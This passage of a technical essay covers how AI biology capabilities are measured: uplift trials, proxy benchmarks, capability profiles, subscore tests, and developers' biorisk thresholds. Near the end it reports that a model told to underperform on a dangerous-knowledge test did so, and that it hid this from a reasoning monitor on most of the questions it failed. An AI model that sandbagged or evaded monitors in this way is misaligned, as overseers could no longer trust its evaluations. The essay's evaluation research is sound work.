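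To test that, researchers would have to give different models to different groups. If 5% of people succeed with one model and 10% with another, a trial needs about 430 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial of 153 people cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of its co-authors for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Counting the steps people complete would be cheaper than counting how many people finish, because almost everyone completes some steps.

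The laboratory tasks may also have been harder. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an earlier test by OpenAI in which GPT-4 gave 100 participants at most a mild, non-significant advantage on written tasks. By 2025, newer models were producing large gains on tasks done at a computer. If laboratory work requires more of the same ability, gains there would appear later, and one dimension would explain all three results.

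Some of the problems in the laboratory were analytical rather than practical. To assemble DNA, participants needed a model to analyse sequences and recommend fragments and reagents, and the models often got these wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models' answers often looked plausible but were wrong. LAB-Bench tests these skills with its sequence and cloning questions, so an ordinary benchmark can measure some of the weaknesses that appeared in the laboratory.

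Tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire only through practice, is the usual explanation for the gap, and it probably contributed, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any language model. But growing cells also requires much tacit knowledge, and more than half of the people without models succeeded at it. A model's programs also worked in ABC-Bench's laboratory runs, where a robot handled the liquids.

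The participants' skill at using the models matters too. METR's post argues that trials like this measure a model's ability combined with people's ability to use it, and that many people are slow to learn how. Forty percent of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. But participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped much.

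### Laboratory evidence on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of 2026 models. The closest substitute is *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a SecureBio and RAND study of the old trial's transcripts. It reports that the mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also finds that 2026 models give more accurate advice, including the right DNA fragments and assembly method in a case where a mid-2025 model got both wrong. A new trial would therefore probably find more uplift, but better advice doesn't help people who can't recognise it or carry it out.

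The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more positive, even about older models. In December 2025, it reported from internal studies that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. That success is uplift only if fewer people succeed without a model, and five people in the trial by Hong and colleagues completed the core tasks with the internet alone. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat one trial as conclusive about mid-2025 models.

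### What a proxy can rule out

Developers seldom have time for laboratory trials before a release, so they mostly use proxies, which are easier tests that stand in for the real task. Ho and Berg's June 2025 review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, covered the biological-risk tests of eight developers. Benchmarks made up about 40% of these tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind.

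Much of their criticism is about what the tests cover. The planted errors in ProtocolQA may differ from real ones, and a person with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol. Few tests covered physical skill or access to a laboratory. Most of the public benchmarks were also saturated.

Outsiders couldn't tell what the private tests measured. Anthropic, for example, set a threshold for concern at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which would put the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic didn't explain how high the scores could go. Some of the secrecy protects dangerous details, but Ho and Berg doubt that all of it does.

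Even so, they argue that a model that does badly on a proxy probably adds little risk, because it can't help much with the real task if it lacks a skill the task requires. They consider a good score ambiguous, because a model with that skill may still lack others the task requires.

A hypothetical example shows how uneven the evidence is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models could give a novice substantial help with some laboratory procedure. Of those 100, 95 pass a proxy test, but because the test is easier than the real task, 540 of the other 900 also pass.

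- Of the 365 models that fail, 5 could help a novice, or 1.4%.
- Of the 635 models that pass, 95 could help a novice, or 15%.

Before the test, the chance for any model was 10%. Failing lowers it to about 1.4%, while passing raises it only to 15%.

The defence depends on capable models rarely failing. If refusals or a faulty harness made half of the 100 capable models fail, then 50 of the 410 failing models, or 12%, could help a novice. A failing model would then be slightly more likely to have that ability than an untested one. Failing a proxy also can't rule out the ability to do the real task if that task doesn't require the skill the proxy tests. Ho and Berg see this weakness in ProtocolQA.

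A laboratory trial is itself a proxy for what people could do outside it. Ho and Berg say that such trials may overstate uplift by supplying a laboratory that most people lack, or understate it by ending before a determined person would give up.

Reassuringly low scores are also becoming rarer. According to METR's post, developers could rely on benchmarks until recently because models did worse than experts on them, but this is no longer true of most benchmarks. Hindustan Times reports that leading experts average 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the latest models score between 55% and 61%.

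## How to build a capability profile

A capability profile is a set of separate scores for one model, one per ability, each with its uncertainty. Many benchmarks already publish something similar. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 363 that gave scores for subsets of their tasks and 91 that did not. But anyone can calculate a score for a subset of tasks, whether or not it measures a separate ability. To build a profile that people can rely on, an evaluator has to:

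1. State the decision that the profile will inform.
2. List candidate abilities from the demands of the relevant tasks.
3. Write matched pairs of tasks that vary one demand at a time.
4. Run every model under the same conditions.
5. Estimate each model's abilities.
6. Test whether each separate score adds information, and merge or drop those that don't.
7. Report the scores with their uncertainty and the test conditions.

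### From a decision to a list of abilities

Suppose a laboratory wants to choose between two AI models. Its biologists would ask the chosen model questions about their experiments and have it analyse sequencing data unsupervised. The evaluator can use this decision to work out which tasks matter, how big a difference between the models would change the choice, and how to count refusals. Here a refusal counts as a failure, because the laboratory cares about what it can obtain from the model.

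The evaluator collects typical tasks from the laboratory and lists the abilities each one requires. These might be biological knowledge, experimental reasoning, running code and retrieving records from databases. Every task also requires reading English, so a separate score for it would not help anyone choose between models. The list should be short because each ability needs its own set of test tasks.

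### Writing matched pairs

Suppose the task is to find which of six mice has the wrong sex on its label. Female cells make RNA from a gene called *Xist*, and male cells make RNA from *Ddx3y*, a gene on the Y chromosome. In the version without code, the prompt lists the activity of both genes in each mouse. In the version with code, the agent has to extract those values from a file covering 20,000 genes.

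This pair accidentally varies two demands. The model can see which genes matter from a prompt that lists only two, but not from the file. A model that fails the file version may be able to write the code but not know which genes to look for. The evaluator can fix this by naming both genes in both prompts. The model still has to know which gene goes with which sex.

Pairs for other demands follow the same pattern:

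| Demand | Easier version | Harder version | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Supplies the key fact | Leaves it out | The reasoning after that fact |
| Running code | Supplies the relevant values | Supplies the raw file | The genes named and the question |
| Retrieval | Attaches the database records | Gives only the search criteria | The analysis of the records |
| Choosing a method | Names the method | Gives only the goal | The data and the grading |

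Length is the hardest thing to keep constant. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that putting ten simple additions into one question makes it much harder, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. If the version with code takes many more steps, the evaluator can write short and long versions of the task, each with and without code. Comparing the two long versions then shows the effect of code at a similar length.

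An expert should confirm that both versions of each task have the same answer and are equally easy to guess. The code tool should be available in both, even where the agent doesn't need it, because some models refuse more often when a tool interface is present. Each attempt should start fresh so that the agent can't carry an answer from one version to the other. The evaluator also needs dozens of pairs, far more than the two in DISSECT.

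### Running the models

The evaluator should test all the models within a few days of each other, using the same harness, tools, time limit and type of account for each. The tests should include more than the two models the laboratory is considering, because other models' results help show how hard each task is and whether the abilities are separate.

Missing answers can distort a capability profile. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) tested 37 models on Humanity's Last Exam but could use only 29 in its main analysis. The other eight had too many missing answers, caused by safety filters, failed requests and similar problems. Some of these gaps were concentrated in particular subjects, so counting them as wrong answers could have created a false difference between subjects.

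### The multidimensional item response model

To estimate several abilities at once, the evaluator can extend the two-ability version of the item response model to D abilities. The chance of success is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + a_Dθ_D − d)))

where each weight a is how much the matching ability θ matters for the task. The log-odds of success are the weighted sum of the abilities minus the difficulty d.

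A table of task demands determines the weight of each ability. In the simplest version, an ability gets a weight of 1 if the task requires it and 0 if it doesn't. In an invented example, model A's abilities are 1.5 for knowledge, 1 for reasoning and −2 for coding, and model B's are 1, 0.5 and 1.

| Task | Knowledge | Reasoning | Code | Difficulty | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
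| Recall a gene's function | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82% | 73% |
| Interpret supplied results | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 82% | 62% |
| Get the same results from raw data and interpret them | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 38% | 82% |

For A, the log-odds on the last task are 1.5 + 1 − 2 − 1 = −0.5, which gives 38%.

The last two tasks are a matched pair, so comparing scores on them isolates coding. Requiring code changes A's log-odds from 1.5 to −0.5, a drop of 2, and B's from 0.5 to 1.5, a rise of 1. These changes differ by 3, which is B's lead in coding ability. Knowledge and reasoning cancel out because both versions require them equally. Any extra difficulty that the code version added equally for every model would also cancel out.

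The formula assumes that a strong ability can make up for a weak one, which isn't always true. An agent that can't run code at all can't compensate by knowing more biology. For tasks that need both abilities, a better formula would multiply the chances of success for each one. It would give a model with a 90% chance of getting the biology right and a 10% chance of getting the code to run a 9% chance of completing the task. This kind of formula is harder to fit, though.

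### Why the data can't choose the weights

It might seem better to let the scores determine the weights. The trouble is that many different sets of weights and abilities fit the same scores equally well. With two abilities,

a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ = ½(a₁ + a₂)(θ₁ + θ₂) + ½(a₁ − a₂)(θ₁ − θ₂)

If θ₁ is knowledge and θ₂ is coding, the left side describes models by those two abilities. The right side describes them by their overall strength and by how much better they are at knowledge than at coding. Both sides give the same chance of success on every task, so no amount of data can favour one. The evaluator has to choose between them using the zeros in the demand table. A recall question requires no code, so its weight on coding is 0, but on the right side it would have equal weights on both quantities. With D abilities, the evaluator has to fix at least D² weights in this way, plus a zero point for each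 ability. For four abilities, that is 16 weights and four zero points.

Estimating free weights also requires far more models than anyone has. With four abilities, each question has five unknown numbers (four weights and a difficulty), and 30 models give only 30 right-or-wrong answers to estimate them from. Sharma and colleagues had trouble even with one ability. Depending on where the calculation started, between 14% and 26% of the questions got implausibly large weights, which they had to cap. They also could not use confirmatory factor analysis, the standard method for testing whether scores fit a proposed set of abilities, because 29 models were too few for 428 questions.

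Simulations tested how often data from 29 models would show that abilities in different subject areas are separate. The simulated models had abilities that correlated to a known degree. When the correlation was 0.8, the most sensitive method detected the separation 79% of the time. At 0.9, it did so only about a third of the time.

In the real data, that method showed no sign that questions grouped by subject. The eight subject labels, one of which is biology and medicine, explained 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of answers, close to the 3.1% or so expected by chance if there were only a single ability. But the models' rankings in different subjects agreed less than a single ability predicts. The median correlation was 0.43 instead of the expected 0.68, and fewer than 1% of simulations with one ability produced a correlation that low. So the subject scores probably do not measure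 clearly separate abilities, but there may be smaller differences that are lost in a single overall score.

An evaluator who fixes the weights still needs more models to estimate how strongly the abilities correlate. With 30 models, an observed correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.90, even if the abilities are measured perfectly. Several models from one developer also provide less information than the same number from different developers.

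Outside information, such as a model's size, can help. Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which a model's size helps to predict its abilities and the abilities predict its scores, with some measurement error. This approach predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods that ignore measurement error. But Zhu notes that developers mostly don't publish the sizes of their leading models.

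### Haberman's test for a separate score

A separate score for one ability, which psychologists call a subscore when it comes from part of a test, is useful only if it measures that ability better than the overall score does. Haberman (2005) proposed guidelines for deciding this in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*. A model's true subscore is the average it would get over endless similar tasks. Its observed subscore differs from this average because of luck and the choice of tasks.

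The test compares two ways of estimating the true subscore, one from the observed subscore and one from the total score. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, measure each by how much it reduces the mean squared error compared with giving everyone the average:

- Reduction from the subscore = r_s
- Reduction from the total = ρ² × r_x

The subscore is worth reporting if r_s is larger than ρ² × r_x, where r_s and r_x are the reliabilities of the subscore and the total, and ρ is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total. Reliability is the correlation between scores on a test and on an equivalent test.

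Suppose an evaluator has a retrieval score from 40 tasks, with a reliability of 0.70. The total has a reliability of 0.92, and the two true scores correlate at 0.90. The reduction from the total is

0.90² × 0.92 = 0.81 × 0.92 = 0.745

Since 0.70 is less than 0.745, the total predicts a model's true retrieval ability better than the retrieval score does, so the evaluator should not report the retrieval score by itself. The score would be worth reporting if its reliability were 0.85. *Module 38 Subscores III Predicting Subscore Value* (2025) expresses the same comparison as a ratio, which must be above 1 for a subscore to be worth reporting. The ratio is 0.94 when the reliability is 0.70 and 1.14 when it is 0.85.

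More tasks would raise the reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that making the set k times longer changes its reliability from r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Going from 0.70 to 0.85 requires a k of 2.43, or about 97 retrieval tasks instead of 40. This assumes that the extra tasks are similar to the existing ones and barely change the total.

A score can fail even when its reliability is high. Sinharay and colleagues describe a school test whose 55-question vocabulary score had a reliability of 0.85. The score failed because true vocabulary and the true total were almost the same, and the total reduced the error by 0.87.

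They also report a survey of 25 educational and professional tests, 16 of which had no subscore worth reporting. In simulations, a subscore needed about 20 questions and a correlation below about 0.85 with the other subscores, after correcting for unreliability, to be worth reporting. Subscores based on few questions can mislead badly. Sinharay and colleagues divided a test for trainee teachers into equivalent forms with ten mathematics and ten science questions each. Of the 384 people who looked strong in mathematics and weak in science on one form, only 68% did better in mathematics than in science on another.

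A subscore that fails the test can still improve an estimate. The table below shows how much each estimate reduced the error on the full teachers' test, which had 30 questions per subject.

| Subject | Subscore alone | Total alone | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

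Only the mathematics score was worth reporting by itself, but the weighted average was best in every subject. It makes weaknesses harder to spot, though, because it pulls unusual scores towards the value predicted from the total score. An imaginary candidate in the module scores 12 out of 30 in mathematics but close to the average overall, and the weighted average raises her mathematics score to 14.4. An evaluator worried about a rare but serious weakness should publish the unadjusted score as well.

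### Applying the test to AI models

A score's reliability depends on which models are in the sample. Because models of the same age differ less in ability, a score that is reliable across several generations may be much less reliable among the models on sale today. The laboratory is choosing between current models, so reliability among those models is what matters.

Thousands of people took the teachers' test, while an evaluator may have 30 models. Sinharay (2019) shows how to use standard statistical tests to decide whether a subscore adds value, but with so few models the results will often be inconclusive. Merging two abilities, such as knowledge and experimental reasoning, gives a broader score based on more tasks.

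Haberman's test doesn't show whether a separate score helps to predict anything else. The evaluator can check this with a predictive test like Zhu's, by hiding the scores on some tasks and predicting them once from the profile and once from the average. For the laboratory, the best tasks to use would be its own recent analyses that have known results.

### Three existing designs

ADeLe, UBio-ARCK and a four-axis extension of Epoch AI's capability index all give a model several scores.

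| Design | Dimensions | Fixed or estimated | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe | 18 demand scales | Fixed in advance | The demand level at which a model succeeds half the time |
| UBio-ARCK | Knowledge, reasoning, craft, autonomy | Fixed in advance | The highest level a model passes, plus a margin |
| Four-axis index | Four axes, named afterwards | Estimated from scores | A multidimensional item response model |

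**ADeLe.** Zhou and colleagues wrote a scoring guide for each of 18 demands a question can make, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and the time a task would take a person. GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each demand, from 0 to 5 or more. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues use only questions on which no other demand is rated higher than the one being measured. They plot the model's success rate against the level of that demand, and the score is the level at which the model would succeed half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its percentage of correct answers but leave the 4.3 unchanged. The score also doesn't depend on which other models they tested, unlike an ability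 from factor analysis. The method isolates a demand less cleanly than a matched pair does, because another demand can be equally high and cause the failure.

The ratings predict which questions a model will get right. Given one question that a model solved and one that it failed, a predictor trained on the ratings gave the solved one the higher chance about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% for unfamiliar tasks and 75% for unfamiliar benchmarks. These results are limited evidence for 18 separate abilities, because the ratings would predict success even if models had a single ability and the ratings only measured difficulty. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the dimensions predicted almost as well as the full set.

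Differences between the models are better evidence. Knowledge scores mostly rose with model size, while reasoning scores were higher in models trained to reason at length before answering, including fairly small ones. This suggests at least two abilities. But the sample had only 15 models, none newer than early 2025. The natural sciences scale also combines biology with physics and chemistry, so a biology profile would need more specific scales.

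IQuest Lab designed UBio-ARCK for the life sciences. Experts label each task with a category and a level from 1 to 5. The categories include craft, which means producing something that meets set requirements, such as code or a protein sequence, and autonomy, which means planning, using tools and correcting mistakes. A model passes a level if its average score at that level reaches a threshold.

The profiles on research tasks differ in ways that an average would hide:

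| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Craft | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0 | 3.0 | about 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

None of the 17 models scored above 1.1 for autonomy. IQuest Lab explains that the tasks rarely require tools or repeated attempts, so the low scores reflect the tests more than the models. A reader who saw only the profile could conclude that GPT-5.5 can't work independently. IQuest Lab left out all Claude models because they refused too many tasks.

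UBio-ARCK's scoring rules limit what its scores can show about separate abilities. Autonomy can't be more than one level above the lower of knowledge and reasoning, and craft can't be more than one level above reasoning. IQuest Lab intends these caps to prevent unsupported claims, but they also tend to make the scores rise together, so a correlation between them isn't evidence of a general ability. The page gives no intervals for the scores in these profiles.

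The **four-axis index** applies the multidimensional item response model to scores on whole benchmarks. Each axis takes its name from the benchmarks that weigh most heavily on it: abstract puzzles ("fluid intelligence"), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-and-answer tests. Biology questions fall on the same axis as chemistry and advanced mathematics, so the index can't show whether biology contains several abilities.

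It shows how hard free dimensions are to estimate. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average model or group of people has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated calculations produced two different sets of axes. The developers got a consistent set by assuming that experts are at least as good as less expert people at everything and that new models in a series usually improve. Even then, 4 of 10 calculations placed the human groups differently on the agentic axis. The fourth axis may mostly reflect when models were tested, since AI developers stopped running its main benchmarks in about mid-2024.

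Four axes predicted held-out scores far better than one did. But the data include people, who find the puzzles easy and the science questions hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. So some of the improvement comes from differences between people and AI models, and isn't evidence that AI models differ from each other in four ways.

### When experts choose the wrong categories

Fixing the dimensions in advance makes them easier to estimate, but experts may choose categories that don't match how models differ. Sinharay and colleagues describe a computer literacy test for people, for which a committee identified seven areas of skill. The results showed only one factor, so the publisher reports one score. An expert category can also combine skills that vary separately. "Data analysis" might include writing code and spotting faulty data, and a model could be good at only one of them.

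The ADeLe Team argues that estimated factors have a worse problem, because they miss any ability that all or none of the tested models have, and the models change every few months. The results also depend on the analyst's choices. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, while a study cited by Zhu found eight in 60 models. Zhu attributes such differences partly to the rules for deciding how many factors to keep.

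A category can therefore be useful to the laboratory without being a dimension. If no current model can recognise a contaminated sample, the laboratory needs to know that, even though a score of zero for every model would not help it choose one. But the laboratory can't treat the category as a separate ability on which models differ.

Evaluators can test whether the experts' categories match the differences between models by comparing them with many random groupings of the same tasks, using groups the same sizes as the categories. If category scores predict results on hidden tasks no better than scores from the random groups do, the profile should have fewer scores. Evaluators can also look for patterns within a category. If models that do unexpectedly well on one half of the "data analysis" tasks tend to do badly on the other half, the category probably needs splitting.

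The ADeLe Team reports that the initial choice of categories matters little, as long as evaluators then build predictive models and keep the dimensions useful for the tasks in question. This is plausible for broad sets of categories, where a missing skill will usually overlap with several others. The approach doesn't help if the experts who chose the categories omitted a demand altogether. A profile without any task that requires retrieval will not show that a model is bad at retrieval, however well the evaluator analyses the scores.

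### An invented profile

Suppose the evaluator has tested 30 models for the laboratory. Knowledge and experimental reasoning were too closely related to justify separate scores, so the evaluator merged them into "biological judgement". The coding score, with a reliability of 0.85, passed Haberman's test, but the retrieval score, with a reliability of 0.70, did not.

The profile of the two models gives success rates instead of estimated abilities, to make it easier to read. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

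| Score | Model A | Model B | B minus A (points) | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological judgement, results supplied | 84% (77 to 91) | 76% (68 to 84) | −8 (−18 to 2) | 100 tasks; Python available but not needed |
| The same tasks from raw data | 48% (38 to 58) | 71% (62 to 80) | 23 (10 to 36) | 100 tasks; Python needed |
| Effect of requiring code (points) | −36 (−47 to −25) | −5 (−14 to 4) | 31 (17 to 45) | The 100 matched pairs |
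| Retrieving database records | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 40 tasks, too few for a reliable score |
| Refusals | 0 | 3 | 3 | Counted as failures; all on raw-data tasks |

Both models ran once on each version of each task, in the same harness and with a two-hour limit. The runs took place in the first week of October 2026, through ordinary paid accounts.

Each interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate and accounts for both the choice of tasks and chance. The interval for B's lead with code is based on the 47 tasks that only one model solved, of which A solved 12 and B solved 35. The interval for the last difference, 31 points, is calculated by treating the two models' changes as independent.

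B is clearly better at analysing raw data. Its three refusals barely matter, because solving all three tasks would have raised its score only from 71% to 74%. A may be better at questions about experiments, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so the laboratory could reasonably choose on price. The averages of the two versions, 66% for A and 73.5% for B, would have made B look better for both uses.

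The laboratory still doesn't know whether either model can find the right records in a database. If the job requires this, the laboratory should supply the records itself or pay for about 60 more retrieval tasks before relying on either model.

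## When a policy decision needs a profile and when one number is enough

A developer that misjudges whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon risks far more than the time and money a laboratory loses by picking the wrong model. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore define capability thresholds in advance and add safeguards when a model reaches one. To apply a threshold, they have to turn many test results into one yes-or-no answer.

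### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI has two biological thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests for High capability. All four are about fixing laboratory work that has gone wrong, because OpenAI thinks practical skill is one of the main obstacles for novices. For three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The threshold for the tacit knowledge test comes from the experts' most common answers.

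| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols (open-ended ProtocolQA) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI uses the last column, which is an upper bound on ability. Three of the four scores are above their thresholds, so as a precaution OpenAI treats Astra as High. It says laboratory studies might change this conclusion. The tacit-knowledge score is above its threshold only because of refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or avoided 16, so it would have to know the answers to at least 10 of those 16 to reach 80%.

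In the four tests for Critical, a model predicts the results of biological experiments. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it isn't Critical. OpenAI chose preliminary thresholds for the three newest tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so what counts as a worrying score depends on expert judgement. After that, the only arithmetic is counting the tests a model passes. The card gives no rule for how many it has to pass, so it's unclear what OpenAI would have decided if Astra had passed two of the four tests for High.

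### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns whether a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical and biological weapons. CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording of CB-2 was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic calls the change a clarification. A change like this can alter the standard against which the same test scores are judged.

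For CB-1, Anthropic relies largely on comparisons between models. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that a model passes the threshold. It applies the CB-1 protections anyway, because Opus 5 is broadly more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it already treated as having CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic reports that it has since given Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections. Comparing models this way comes close to assuming that capability has a single dimension, since Anthropic infers that a model with more general ability has at least as much dangerous ability. If the inference is wrong, legitimate users face unnecessary restrictions.

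Anthropic did not rely on the same inference for CB-2. It judged Opus 5 to be weaker in biology than Claude Mythos 5, a more restricted model, even though Opus 5 did about as well on the automated biology tests, and slightly better on some. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a gap well within the margins of error.

Its main example was a project in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to a target protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered 30 ranked designs. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt, after dropping the requirement to avoid the second protein, and nothing on its second. Anthropic attributes this to the model checking its own work too much. Three runs are too few to establish a difference in ability, and the harness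 may have contributed to the results. Opus 5 was silent for the last 8 hours of the second attempt, much as it was in LatchBio's tests when it waited for background jobs that never returned.

The comparison mattered because Mythos 5 was a close case. Its system card, *Claude Fable 5*, places it below CB-2 but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Expert judgement also decided the classification of its successor, Mythos 5.1. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2, but objects that the decision may depend on fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons.

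Anthropic's automated tests alone can't settle the question. Opus 5 reached the level Anthropic calls "notable" on both automated tests for CB-2, and Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic describes the skills in these tests as necessary but not sufficient for the danger.

### Four rules for combining scores

A developer that wanted a formula could average the scores, require a minimum on every ability, raise an alarm if any one ability is high, or multiply the success rates along a chain of steps. Suppose a project has four steps, and each score is the chance that a model completes one of them. Model A scores 0.7 on every step. Model B scores 1.0, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.1.

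| Rule | Number to compare with a threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean score | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Minimum on every ability | Lowest score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Alarm on any one ability | Highest score | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Chain of steps | Product of the scores | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The average can't separate the models. A is more capable by the minimum and the product, and B by the alarm rule.

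The choice of rule would also have affected the decision about Astra. With refusals counted as successes, Astra averages 65.5% on the four tests for High, above the average threshold of 50.4%, so it passes by the average. It also passes by the alarm rule, but it fails if it has to reach every threshold, because it misses the one for ProtocolQA. Multiplying the scores would make no sense, since the four tests aren't successive steps of one project.

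An average is reasonable if strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. The alarm rule is better if one ability is dangerous by itself, and the minimum is better if a task requires all of them. If four tests have independent errors and each has a 5% chance of flagging a safe model, the alarm rule will wrongly flag a safe model 19% of the time. If each test has a 90% chance of flagging a dangerous model, the minimum will miss a dangerous model 34% of the time. A developer that fears a missed danger more than an unnecessary safeguard should prefer the alarm rule. OpenAI's treatment of Astra is closer to the alarm rule than to the minimum.

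### When the steps are not independent

The exact chance of completing four steps is

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

where P(2 | 1) is the chance of completing step 2 after completing step 1, and so on. Multiplying the four separate scores gives the right answer if success at the earlier steps doesn't change the chance of success at the later ones.

That assumption can be wrong because one problem can cause several failures. If A fails all four steps in the same 30% of attempts, perhaps because its harness breaks, it completes the project 70% of the time, not 24%. If its failures overlap as little as possible, it never completes the project, because four failure rates of 30% add up to more than 100%. From the four scores alone, we can therefore conclude only that A's chance is between 0 and 0.70. B's is between 0 and 0.10, because a project can't succeed more often than its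 least reliable step.

An undetected mistake can also make later steps harder. For example, a DNA design might pass its own test but contain a flaw that ruins the experiment two steps later.

Retries have the opposite effect. With three independent tries at each step, A's chance of finishing rises from 0.24 to 0.90, and B's from 0.07 to 0.26. Retrying requires someone to notice that a step has failed, which is itself a skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring recovery from failure separately, along with finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting and physical work.

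Applying the product to real benchmarks is also problematic, because a model that answers 70% of a set of questions correctly doesn't necessarily have a 70% chance of completing the corresponding step in a laboratory.

### When something else supplies the missing ability

B looks safer if the project requires every step to succeed, because it nearly always fails the last one. But if a specialised program raised either model's chance on that step to 0.9, B's chance of finishing would rise to 0.63 and A's only to 0.31. Even without that program, someone could use B for the first two steps and A for the other two. Their chance of finishing would be 1.0 × 1.0 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is higher than with either model alone. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists malicious actors who use several models in combination among the cases that safeguards need to address.

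In a RAND report, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on specialised biology programs. Many scored about 80% when asked which program performs a given function, such as designing a protein, but all of them did worse when the question described a realistic research scenario. The researchers then had agents operate two programs, one that predicts how variants of a protein behave and one that designs proteins. The agents often succeeded, but most were inconsistent, and their success depended on the protein. Many failures came from mishandling data or from trouble working unsupervised. Adding biological detail to the instructions didn't reliably help.

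A tool can therefore fill a gap in a model's abilities only if the model can operate it. Many such tools are easy to obtain, though. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a survey in which 61.5% of the biological AI tools classified as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cautions that the tools aren't all equally risky.

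A person can also supply what a model lacks. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Donoughe, who was stepping down as head of SecureBio's AI group, argues that scientists and AI systems increasingly produce knowledge together, so measuring the model alone can mislead. For example, a virologist who uses B might need help with every step except the one B is bad at.

Astra's one low score among the tests for High was on ProtocolQA, which is about published protocols. This weakness may offer little reassurance because, as Ho and Berg pointed out, a person can often look up the correct version. A weakness is more reassuring if the missing ability is hard to find elsewhere. Physical skill is the usual example, since few novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues completed the core tasks even with a fully equipped laboratory. But a model's lack of physical skill offers no reassurance about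 experienced biologists, who already have it.

A low score could also be deliberate. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately failed. OpenAI doesn't report that Astra underperformed on the biology tests without being told to, but acknowledges that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

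### What an index is good for

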